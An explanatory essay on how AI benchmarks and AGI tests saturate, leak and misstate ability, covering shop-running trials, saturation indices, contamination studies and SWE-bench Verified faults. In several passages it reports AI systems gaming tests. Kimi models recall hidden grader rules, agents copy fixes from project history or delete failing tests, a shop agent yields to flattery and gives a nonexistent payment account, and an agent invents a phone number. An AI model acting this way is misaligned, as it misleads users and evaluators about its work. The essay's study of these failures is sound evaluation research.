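Nobody appears to have published a result from such a test. Anyone who ran it would have to decide how many jobs the machine must pass, because Ng doesn't set a number. A machine that could do 80% of remote jobs would have an 80% chance of passing with one job chosen at random, but only about a 33% chance of passing with five. The right number depends on how wide a range of jobs AGI requires.

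### A month running a shop

Running a business combines many tasks that task-based tests measure separately. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model had to find suppliers, set prices, answer customers and avoid bankruptcy, while people restocked the shop.

Claude's shop began with about $1,000 and ended with a little under $800. An employee asked for a tungsten cube, more orders for metal cubes followed, and Claude sold them at a loss. It didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15. Customers talked it into discounts, and for a while it told them to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

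Later versions with newer models and better tools lost money less often. But in a trial at the *Wall Street Journal* late that year, journalists persuaded the shop to give away most of its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The models in these trials are now several generations old, so the losses are weak evidence of what Fable 5.2 would do. But they show a kind of failure that a test made of written tasks would miss. Claude could easily have calculated the margin on a metal cube, but it lost money because it kept agreeing with friendly, persistent customers.

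### What the tests leave out

Much of what an employee knows is never written down, such as which client hates long emails or why the company stopped using a certain supplier. GDPval puts all the necessary information in the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A new employee would struggle too, but would normally ask someone for the missing details. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index allows this.

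Work that depends on long relationships takes even longer to test. An accountant who has worked with a family business for ten years remembers the last tax dispute and can tell when the owner is hiding bad news. A test lasting a few days could not establish whether a machine can do this.

Responsibility is different because it isn't really an ability. An engineer who approves a bridge can lose her license or face a lawsuit if it collapses, and a client may insist on a human engineer for that reason alone. This could keep people employed long after machines do the calculations better, so a forecast of employment has to account for it. A test for general intelligence can reasonably ignore responsibility, because an engineer doesn't become less intelligent when she moves to a country where her license isn't valid.

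Neither benchmark tests physical work, though Nilsson's list included cleaning. This omission affects office jobs as well. Even if GPT-5.5 writes better reports than a police supervisor, the supervisor still has to take charge at the scene of an accident. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI on a definition limited to intellectual tasks done with a computer, but acknowledges that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

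Brand and Burnham therefore expect high-scoring systems to change jobs more than eliminate them. People would spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as many programmers already do.

### Does automating jobs require general intelligence?

More than half of American workers farmed in 1850, and fewer than 2% do now. Tractors and harvesters took over most of that work without any intelligence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, argues that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of copying what people did, so a machine's human-level abilities may be irrelevant to whether it replaces workers. For example, elevator operators were replaced by buttons, which didn't need to chat with passengers or pull a lever.

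When calculators replaced the people who did arithmetic for a living, those people learned other jobs, which calculators couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues think AI is different. A system that could do all of today's remote work, and wasn't built just to fit those tasks, would probably have many of the general skills that people use to learn new jobs. It could then learn those jobs too.

A score on existing work can't show whether a system meets that condition. A company could train 44 separate systems, one for each occupation in GDPval, and get an excellent score even if none of them could learn a 45th. Nilsson saw this problem in 2005 and argued for a single system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of special-purpose programs. No person can do all 44 of GDPval's occupations, but most people could learn several of them. A better employment test would therefore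 give one system a job that is new to it and measure how long it takes to become useful.

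## Why do benchmarks stop telling systems apart?

A test can rank systems only while their scores differ, and these days they rarely differ for long. New benchmarks for language models "get created and solved with clockwork regularity," according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host estimates that most benchmarks last for months and the very best for a year or two. GPQA took about two years to saturate, which is long by that estimate.

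### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top systems' scores are near the highest score it seems to allow and too close together for the differences to be statistically reliable. That ceiling can be lower than 100%. Lee puts MMLU's ceiling at about 93% because of errors in its answer key, and leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

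If the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable but still well below the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in a summary also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the example of ARC-AGI-1 before models that reasoned at length began to outscore the rest. Unlike a saturated benchmark, which has little room left for higher scores, a stagnated one can become useful again when a new kind of system appears.

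Saturation also differs from reaching human level. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the leading models have passed OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, but their scores still differ enough to tell them apart easily. With the developers' own memory features, the same models all score close to 100%, so whether a benchmark is saturated can depend on the harness.

Some researchers use simpler rules. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) counts a test as saturated when more than half of the models tested score above 80%. This rule is easy to apply, but the result depends on which models are in the sample. Adding a few dozen weak models could make a saturated test count as unsaturated, even though the test would be no better at separating the strong ones.

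### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation on a scale from 0 to 1, using the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of questions, n:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, which is roughly how large a gap chance alone would typically produce. R is the actual gap divided by SE. When R is close to zero, S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of at least 0.7 high saturation and an S of at least 0.9 very high saturation.

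Here are three cases for a test with 400 questions.

| Best and fifth-best scores | SE | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 92% | 0.078 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 80% and 50% | 0.143 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| 30% and 29% | 0.144 | 0.07 | 0.995 |

In the first case, a gap of three percentage points could easily arise by chance, so saturation is high. In the second, the gap is twice the standard error, so the test separates the best system from the fifth.

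The third case shows a weakness of the index. All five systems fail at least 70% of the questions, so they have plenty of room to improve, yet S is higher than in the first case. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling, which puts the best system at the ceiling by definition, so only the closeness of the scores affects S. They acknowledge that a high S may therefore indicate stagnation. For example, LiveBench, which regularly gets new questions, had an S of 0.99 when its top scores were only about 79%.

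The other unusual choice is the square root of n. An ordinary standard error would divide by n itself, but some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and Akhtar and colleagues didn't want size to dominate the index. In effect, they treat a test of 400 questions as if it had 20. With the ordinary formula, S in the first case would fall from 0.86 to 0.05. When they tried the ordinary formula on real benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed (the correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. Most moved just one category, but this is still a reason to trust the ranking more than the categories.

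### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which leading developers had used in their own reports. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, or nearly half, including 14 where it was very high. This share is rough because it depends on the formula and includes some benchmarks that have merely stagnated.

Akhtar and colleagues also examined which properties of a benchmark, such as its age, size, languages and answer format, predicted saturation. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to any fixed test. The trend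 is probably also partly due to people having written the older tests to challenge much weaker models.

The result for size follows partly from the formula. If the best and fifth-best systems score 95% and 92%, S is 0.86 on a test with 400 questions and 0.23 on one with 40,000. But longer tests do have a real advantage, because a three-point lead on 400 questions is only 12 questions, and a few lucky guesses or errors in the answer key could erase it.

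Several popular safeguards made no detectable difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but largely because they were 16 months younger on average. Most surprisingly, keeping tests private didn't seem to help.

That finding deserves little weight, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy had no effect and every benchmark had the same 48% chance of being saturated, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four private ones was. So even if all four had escaped saturation, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Privacy could therefore give a good deal of protection without the study detecting it. It wouldn't give complete protection, though, because a system can get better at a task without seeing the test.

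Akhtar and colleagues found some evidence that tests written by experts take longer to saturate, and they gave ARC-AGI as an example of one that had remained unsaturated despite years of exposure. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model it had verified that year scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Models have since nearly solved both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so expert design may have delayed saturation but did not prevent it as models improved.

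### Passing without being general

Some people propose a benchmark score as a criterion for AGI because they believe only a general system could reach it. When a benchmark saturates, many systems have often reached that score, including some that nobody would call general.

SNIPS, which tests whether a model can recognize what a user wants, is an extreme case from the 41-model study that used the 80% rule. Of the 41 models, 32 scored above 80% on it. Even BLOOM-7B, a small and dated model, scored 91.4%, though its aggregate score across the study's tests was only 0.208 out of 1. A high score on SNIPS therefore no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones.

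A developer can also reach a threshold by building a system for one test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a solver from Poetiq that has a language model write a program for each ARC-AGI puzzle, runs the program, corrects its errors, and combines the results of several attempts. When an observer objected that this might not transfer to real applications, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialized but the larger system behind it was for general use. Poetiq's claim about the larger system may be true, but the solver's score on the puzzles is not evidence for it.

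Saturation also makes a benchmark's ranking of models unreliable, and rankings are normally more dependable than absolute scores. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes an experiment with ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s. Researchers built a replacement called ImageNot from messy web data, making it the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Absolute scores, however, don't carry over even between similar datasets. A benchmark's ranking can therefore help predict how models will compare elsewhere, but saturation leaves only the absolute scores, which are what thresholds for AGI are based on.

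### Nothing above the ceiling

A school arithmetic test can't distinguish a good pupil from a professor of mathematics. Similarly, if two AI systems both score 98% on a test, it can't show whether they are nearly identical or very far apart in ability.

A benchmark can detect differences with one model and miss them with a stronger one. *SimGuide* (2026) compares ways of giving an AI agent information about a user's preferences, to see which helps it plan best. It makes the same five comparisons with three models. Its benchmark detected a difference in all five with Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, in three with GPT-4o, and in only two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude got a perfect score on most tasks under four of the six conditions, so a better description of the user could do little to improve its results. Someone who had tested only Claude might have concluded that the descriptions were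 equally good.

Saturation can also make progress appear to slow down. A model that goes from 96% to 98% has halved its errors, but on a chart the gain looks much smaller than a rise from 40% to 60%. If some of the remaining questions have wrong official answers, the curve will flatten however quickly the models improve.

METR's time horizons have no maximum, so as METR runs out of hard tasks, the estimates become less certain instead of leveling off. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

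Developers usually stop reporting scores on a test once it is saturated, so their new models can't be compared on it with older and smaller ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no scores for MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, the two benchmarks on which Indian models do best. It also warns that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since a developer may leave out a test because it is expensive or the result is unflattering.

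### Choosing questions that models fail

Once a test saturates, researchers look for something that current systems can't do. Epoch AI's podcast *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends this approach. In one example, Epoch's staff laid out the labeled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part was first used. The top models scored about 40%. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, says that any useful task an AI system still can't do after half a day's effort could be the start of a new benchmark.

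This is a sensible way to find tests that separate the leading systems. But, as with Humanity's Last Exam, it makes the scores misleading as a measure of overall ability. Tests chosen this way can make systems look less general than they are, while old tests can make them look more general.

The choice of questions can also create the appearance of progress. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. The test's makers run it once, keep the roughly 100 questions it happened to miss, and report an initial score of zero. If they run the same model again, it will get about 90 of those 100 right. In practice, models get some questions wrong every time, so the jump would be smaller, but part of the early rise on any test built this way may come from how the questions were chosen.

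Models that help select a benchmark's questions are at a particular disadvantage. MMLU-Pro excludes questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. If exactly four of the other seven models got a question right, a correct answer from the eighth brings the total to five and removes the question, while a wrong answer keeps it. So whenever a model's vote decides whether a question stays, the questions that stay are the ones it got wrong. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score on the remaining questions, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

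Li then measured the effect with stored results on the original MMLU. Voting lowered a model's score on the surviving questions by about 6.5 points with random panels of eight models, and by about one point with panels of 64, because a single vote mattered less often. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept from MMLU, five of the eight panel models scored 1.7 points lower than similar models that hadn't voted, after adjusting for their scores on the full test. A later review also removed questions, so the panel may not account for the whole gap.

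Selecting questions hard enough to separate strong models can leave a benchmark unable to rank weak ones. Li's comparison included 31 models that had scored below 40% on the full set of MMLU questions. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, they all scored between 24% and 27%, which is about what random guessing would produce.

Hard questions may also be bad questions. Phang and colleagues found in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) that keeping the items a model fails tends to select items on which human annotators disagree. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam are probably a later example. Bowman and Dahl argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that collecting examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

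A better way to judge generality is to decide which tasks matter before seeing which ones models fail, and to keep the ones that turn out to be easy. Such a test would saturate sooner and be worse at ranking the leading models, but a score of 90% would mean that the system could do about 90% of what the test's makers considered important. Researchers who want both to judge generality and to rank the leading models could report scores for the whole set and for its hardest part.

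### Refreshing and retiring tests

Test makers can keep updating a test instead of replacing it, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) lists several ways to do so. RealTimeQA and LiveBench get new questions regularly, sometimes every week. For Dynabench, people work with a model to write questions it gets wrong, and repeat the process over several rounds. New questions make it harder to succeed by memorizing old ones, but they restore the differences between systems' scores only if they are also harder. This may be why LiveBench had such a high saturation index despite its updates.

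Another approach is to choose a type of task that can get much harder without changing its form. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a system has to recreate an existing program from its documentation, and it can run the original but can't see the code. The program might be a tiny utility that lists files or, in principle, one with millions of lines of code. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, intended the benchmark to be very hard, but AI systems could do many of the early tasks before it came out. To make it harder, he would only need to find larger programs rather than invent a new test.

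Epoch suggests dropping at least one of the features that made reasoning tests convenient. The tests could use pictures as well as text, take much longer, have answers that are hard to grade, or go beyond what human experts can do. Each option takes more time or money. For answers that are hard to grade, Epoch proposes using competitions and journals in which people already judge one another's work. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI systems' proofs.

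At some point it makes more sense to retire a test than to keep using it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) gives seven possible grounds for doing so, including saturation, contamination, many wrong answers in the answer key, and tasks that no longer matter. A benchmark with a few bad questions might only need correcting, with a clear version number so that nobody compares scores from different editions. If the whole task is obsolete, the paper recommends withdrawing the benchmark and publishing a report that explains why, what to use instead, and how to interpret past scores.

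Companies have little reason to retire old benchmarks, because a test on which their model scores 99% is good advertising. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore propose letting outside bodies retire them, with a right of appeal. They suggest, for example, that the European Union's AI Office keep a list of safety tests that developers should no longer rely on. Akhtar and Reuel see a similar need, because regulations that name particular benchmarks can't change as quickly as the benchmarks become outdated. They hope for a public index that tracks saturation continuously, though it would be limited by the quality of the leaderboards that supply its data.

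### When a high score shows mastery

If a test is valid and every leading system gets nearly everything right, the obvious conclusion is that they can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation can be a sign of real progress. A driving examiner needs to know whether people can drive safely, and doesn't need to rank those who pass. A criterion for AGI is also pass or fail, so it doesn't need to rank systems either.

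High scores can mean that systems have mastered the material or that the test fails to detect their weaknesses. The best way to start finding out which is to examine the remaining errors. Suppose five systems each miss 20 of 400 questions. If the errors were random and independent, the chance that all five would miss a given question would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Some questions are harder than others, so a little overlap is normal. But if all five systems miss the same 15 questions, an expert should check those questions. If they are faulty, the systems have probably mastered the material. If they are sound and all involve, say, reading a diagram, the systems share a weakness that their 95% scores don't show.

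The same check works for scores that stop rising well below 100%. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified had automatic tests that rejected working code. When this happens, scores level off more because of flaws in the benchmark than because of the models' limits.

The examiner should then commission new questions from people who follow the original instructions, without removing the ones that models get right. A system that has mastered the task should do about as well on these as on the old ones. It should also be able to handle moderately harder questions. Someone who can add four-digit numbers can also add eight-digit numbers, only more slowly, and a system that can add only the shorter numbers has learned something narrower than addition.

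Results for separate skills are useful too, because a high average can hide a complete failure in a few of them. If the scores hold up on all these checks, the saturated test can serve as one requirement among many for AGI. It would still be worth running on new models, since a model that is better at most things can be worse at a few.

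## When does a score misstate what a system can do?

A benchmark can clearly distinguish stronger AI systems from weaker ones and still misstate what any of them can do. Some scores are too high because the system had seen the questions before or found a way to score without solving them. Others are too low because the questions were faulty or the examiner gave the system too little time, money or equipment. Both kinds of error affected SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI programming that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026.

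### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book. The museum, which Grover visits, claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. It has one room for carrots, another for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads back outside. The paper's main cases are ImageNet, whose creators hoped to cover the whole world of objects, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general-purpose language understanding.

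Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure a general ability such as vision or language. A dataset has a finite number of items, and in practice people choose those that are easy to collect, without a theory of which abilities make up vision or language. A high score therefore supports claims only about those items and others like them. Raji and colleagues don't object to benchmarks for a specific job, such as transcribing speech, because anyone can check whether the test resembles the job.

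Every test is a sample of the tasks that require intelligence, but nobody has a list of all those tasks from which to draw at random. Pollsters can learn about a whole country by questioning a thousand people because they can sample randomly from a known population. This difference is a good reason not to treat any single score as a measurement of general ability, though a well-chosen test can still be some evidence of it.

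Most benchmarks claim to measure something narrower than general intelligence, such as reasoning or writing code. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well benchmark makers support these claims. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences for ones about language model benchmarks and used a small AI model to screen the 2,189 results. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and answered a fixed set of questions about 445 benchmarks.

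About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

The choice of questions can distort a score. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark made of AIME problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

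The percentages are approximate. Two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately, and all the papers date from 2024 or earlier. A test can also be good even if its paper leaves out the evidence for it. Psychologists check a test more directly by seeing whether people's scores on it rise and fall with their scores on tests of the same ability, and not with their scores on tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 AI benchmarks.

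### How scores get too high

Researchers have looked for contamination by, for example, searching public training data for test questions or checking whether a model can complete a question from its first half. Some earlier studies used new questions in the style of a familiar exam and checked whether models did worse on them. A lower score suggests that a model had seen the originals, but the new questions could also have been harder.

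*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence from four base models (language models not yet trained to act as assistants). The researchers gave each model a few solved questions and one to answer, as is usual in such tests, but let it keep writing afterwards. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, including one with its original misspelling of "example." It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

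The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points.

ERNIE could probably have answered many of the leaked questions anyway, so memory probably added less than 16.6 points to its score. The published figures imply that it got about 92% of the leaked GSM8K questions right, and about 86% of the rest. The difference is small, but the model may also have seen some of the remaining questions without reciting them. Its true ability could therefore be anywhere in a wide range, and these tests can no longer narrow it down.

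A developer can also raise a score by training on questions similar to the test's, without using the test's own questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues trained a model called Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). Its accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which it hadn't trained on in any form. It didn't improve on a related test of detective stories, but this is a weak comparison because its accuracy on that test was close to random guessing.

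Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points when only four in 10,000 training items were reworded MuSR problems, a rate the researchers considered realistic. They had found no reworded MuSR problems in Olmo's actual training data, so the experiment only shows what such training can do. But reworded programming problems were common in the data. None of the several published methods the researchers tried for removing test questions caught more than 6.5% of the reworded ones.

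The improvement on the unseen half came from real learning, but the model mostly learned how to do MuSR problems. Anyone who took the higher score as evidence of better general reasoning would overestimate the model.

MaxxBench, created by Lo and Lo, tests for a similar weakness in AI agents that write software. It alters 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of their comparison, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder for anyone, and having programmers try both versions would help check this. But a rule about filenames shouldn't cause a competent programmer much trouble.

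An earlier model, Kimi K3, showed another possible sign of training for tests. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that it kept mentioning a "grader" while working on the company's biology tasks, even when there was none.

Other systems pass by taking shortcuts. In SWE-bench Pro, agents make changes to real software projects, and some models copied the solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings as a result, The Decoder reports. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, notes that searching a project's history can be a legitimate part of programming. But the score then combines the ability to fix a bug with the ability to find someone else's fix.

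A model can also take a shortcut by remembering how a test is graded. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, is to harmonize a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. Hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention ranges. *Benchleaking* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. While working normally, it stated hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

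Some of these cases may be sensible inferences, since a good musician could guess a soprano's usual range. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose study the researchers were repeating, had stronger evidence. They edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model still followed that rule.

Researchers have begun to build tests to catch shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* measures how readily agents exploit a task's tests, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) lets agents see tests of each feature separately, then uses hidden tests that combine the features as a real user would. An agent that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has probably not built what the user asked for.

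Scores can also mislead because developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a company tests 27 versions of a model that are all equally good, and chance typically moves each score up or down by two points. The best of the 27 scores will be about four points too high on average, and an announcement that mentions only that score will make the model look better than it is. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4.

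Outsiders can't easily tell how often scores misstate what a system can do, because they see only the results that companies publish, often without the test conditions. Marie (2026) notes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that in the week GPT-6 Astra came out, published scores suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at programming than both Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The companies had disclosed so little about their harnesses, prompts and tools that the scores might not have been comparable.

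### SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real open-source Python project. The system gets the code as it was before somebody fixed a problem, along with a description of the problem, and has to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had many faulty tasks, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers for each, and published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

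The new test quickly became a standard part of model announcements. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation into whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

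The most common fault was that tests accepted only one particular solution. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation," a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. Other tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't mention. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

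The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A system that failed all of them but solved every other task would score 83.6%, so the best systems seemed to have almost reached the highest score possible without cheating.

But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which were worth about six points. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't explicitly specified in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

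OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recognized, so this part of the investigation shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores.

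A score of about 80% contained errors in both directions. Models lost points when the tests rejected working code, and gained points when they remembered details they couldn't have worked out. These errors partly canceled out, but by an unknown amount that probably differed between models. OpenAI stopped reporting the score because it thought further gains mostly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

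Epoch AI had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low. That is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults are likely to be concentrated. As models improve, they fail fewer of the sound tasks, so faulty tasks account for a larger share of the remaining failures. An error rate that hardly matters when the best score is 30% can therefore make a test useless once the best score reaches 80%.

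OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so they must have been passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may be deserved, since a vague task isn't always impossible. But engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

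### How scores get too low

Faulty questions lower exam scores too, as errors in the answer keys of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam showed. But a system can also fail a sound question for reasons unrelated to the ability the examiner wants to measure.

A score can understate a system's ability when the test requires answers in a particular format. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks require a structure, such as a machine-readable list, that some models find difficult to produce. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket gets the same mark as one that fails to solve it. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also affect the result. Bean and colleagues recommend testing models' formatting separately and letting them try again.

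Missing tools and memory can matter even more, as the dispute over the harness for ARC-AGI-3 showed. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes other obstacles, such as limits on how often an agent may use a website, buttons that don't respond properly, and puzzles designed to keep out bots. People can help an agent past these in a single experiment, but not in hundreds of separate tasks.

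Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the software, produce a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms, and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some login details, but it also invented a phone number for the review form. The experiment cost about $1,000. Only $25 was spent on development, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. With a $100 limit, the agent might well have run out of money while waiting, and it would have looked unable to publish an app.

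Small budgets per task are common because benchmarks have many tasks. An agent built on Claude wrote a C compiler for about $20,000, according to Kapoor and colleagues. A benchmark with 200 tasks of that size would cost $4 million to run on each model. Its makers would probably choose smaller tasks or stop the agents early, and either choice could hide what the agents can do.

A system may also fail a test because it has never encountered the subject. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that a score always combines a system's capacity with its exposure to the material, so no score, high or low, can separate the two.

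### Why failure is weak evidence

If a system completes a task without having seen the answer, it can do the task at least sometimes. But a system can fail for many reasons other than lack of ability, and the examiner has to rule these out before concluding that it can't do the task.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system can do something, and that it never passes the test if it can't. A quick test with a poor prompt and a small budget would reveal the ability only 30% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the system has the ability is still

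0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

so the test has barely changed the picture. If the examiner had tried several prompts, provided suitable tools and allowed plenty of time, the test might have revealed the ability 95% of the time. A failure would then lower the chance to about 5%.

Thorough testing is especially important for dangerous abilities. A company that wants to know whether its model could break into a bank's computers shouldn't be reassured by a few failed attempts, because a criminal might try much harder. Kapoor and colleagues favor measuring the best a system can do, partly because what now takes a lot of help and money may soon be easy and cheap.

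A system's best result from many attempts can also mislead. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, but it is too unreliable for practical work. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues also recommend reporting how often a system succeeds for a given amount of money. More human help also makes it harder to tell whether a result reflects the system's ability or the helpers'.

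Without some limit on the effort spent getting a system to perform well, no test could disprove the claim that it is generally intelligent, because its supporters could always ask for a better prompt or a larger budget. For comparisons with people, a fair limit would be roughly the help a person gets. People can usually ask what a question means, use ordinary tools and correct small mistakes, but they don't get 100 attempts with someone else picking the best one.

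### Checks that help

New questions are the most obvious remedy for contamination, but they don't stay new once developers can see them. According to Epoch AI, programmers wrote new tasks for DeepSWE, the benchmark behind MaxxBench, and never added the solutions to the original projects. Agents work without internet access, so they can't look up an answer, and the grading software checks what the finished program does instead of how the agent wrote it. Despite these precautions, MaxxBench suggests that models may have become too familiar with the tasks.

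*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tries to deal with this by releasing 24 of its 100 programming tasks and withholding the other 76. The plan also includes retiring public tasks from time to time, checking a sample of the grading with an independent judge, and running every model with the same harness at several levels of reasoning effort. A large gap between a model's scores on the public and private tasks would be a warning sign, provided the two sets are equally hard.

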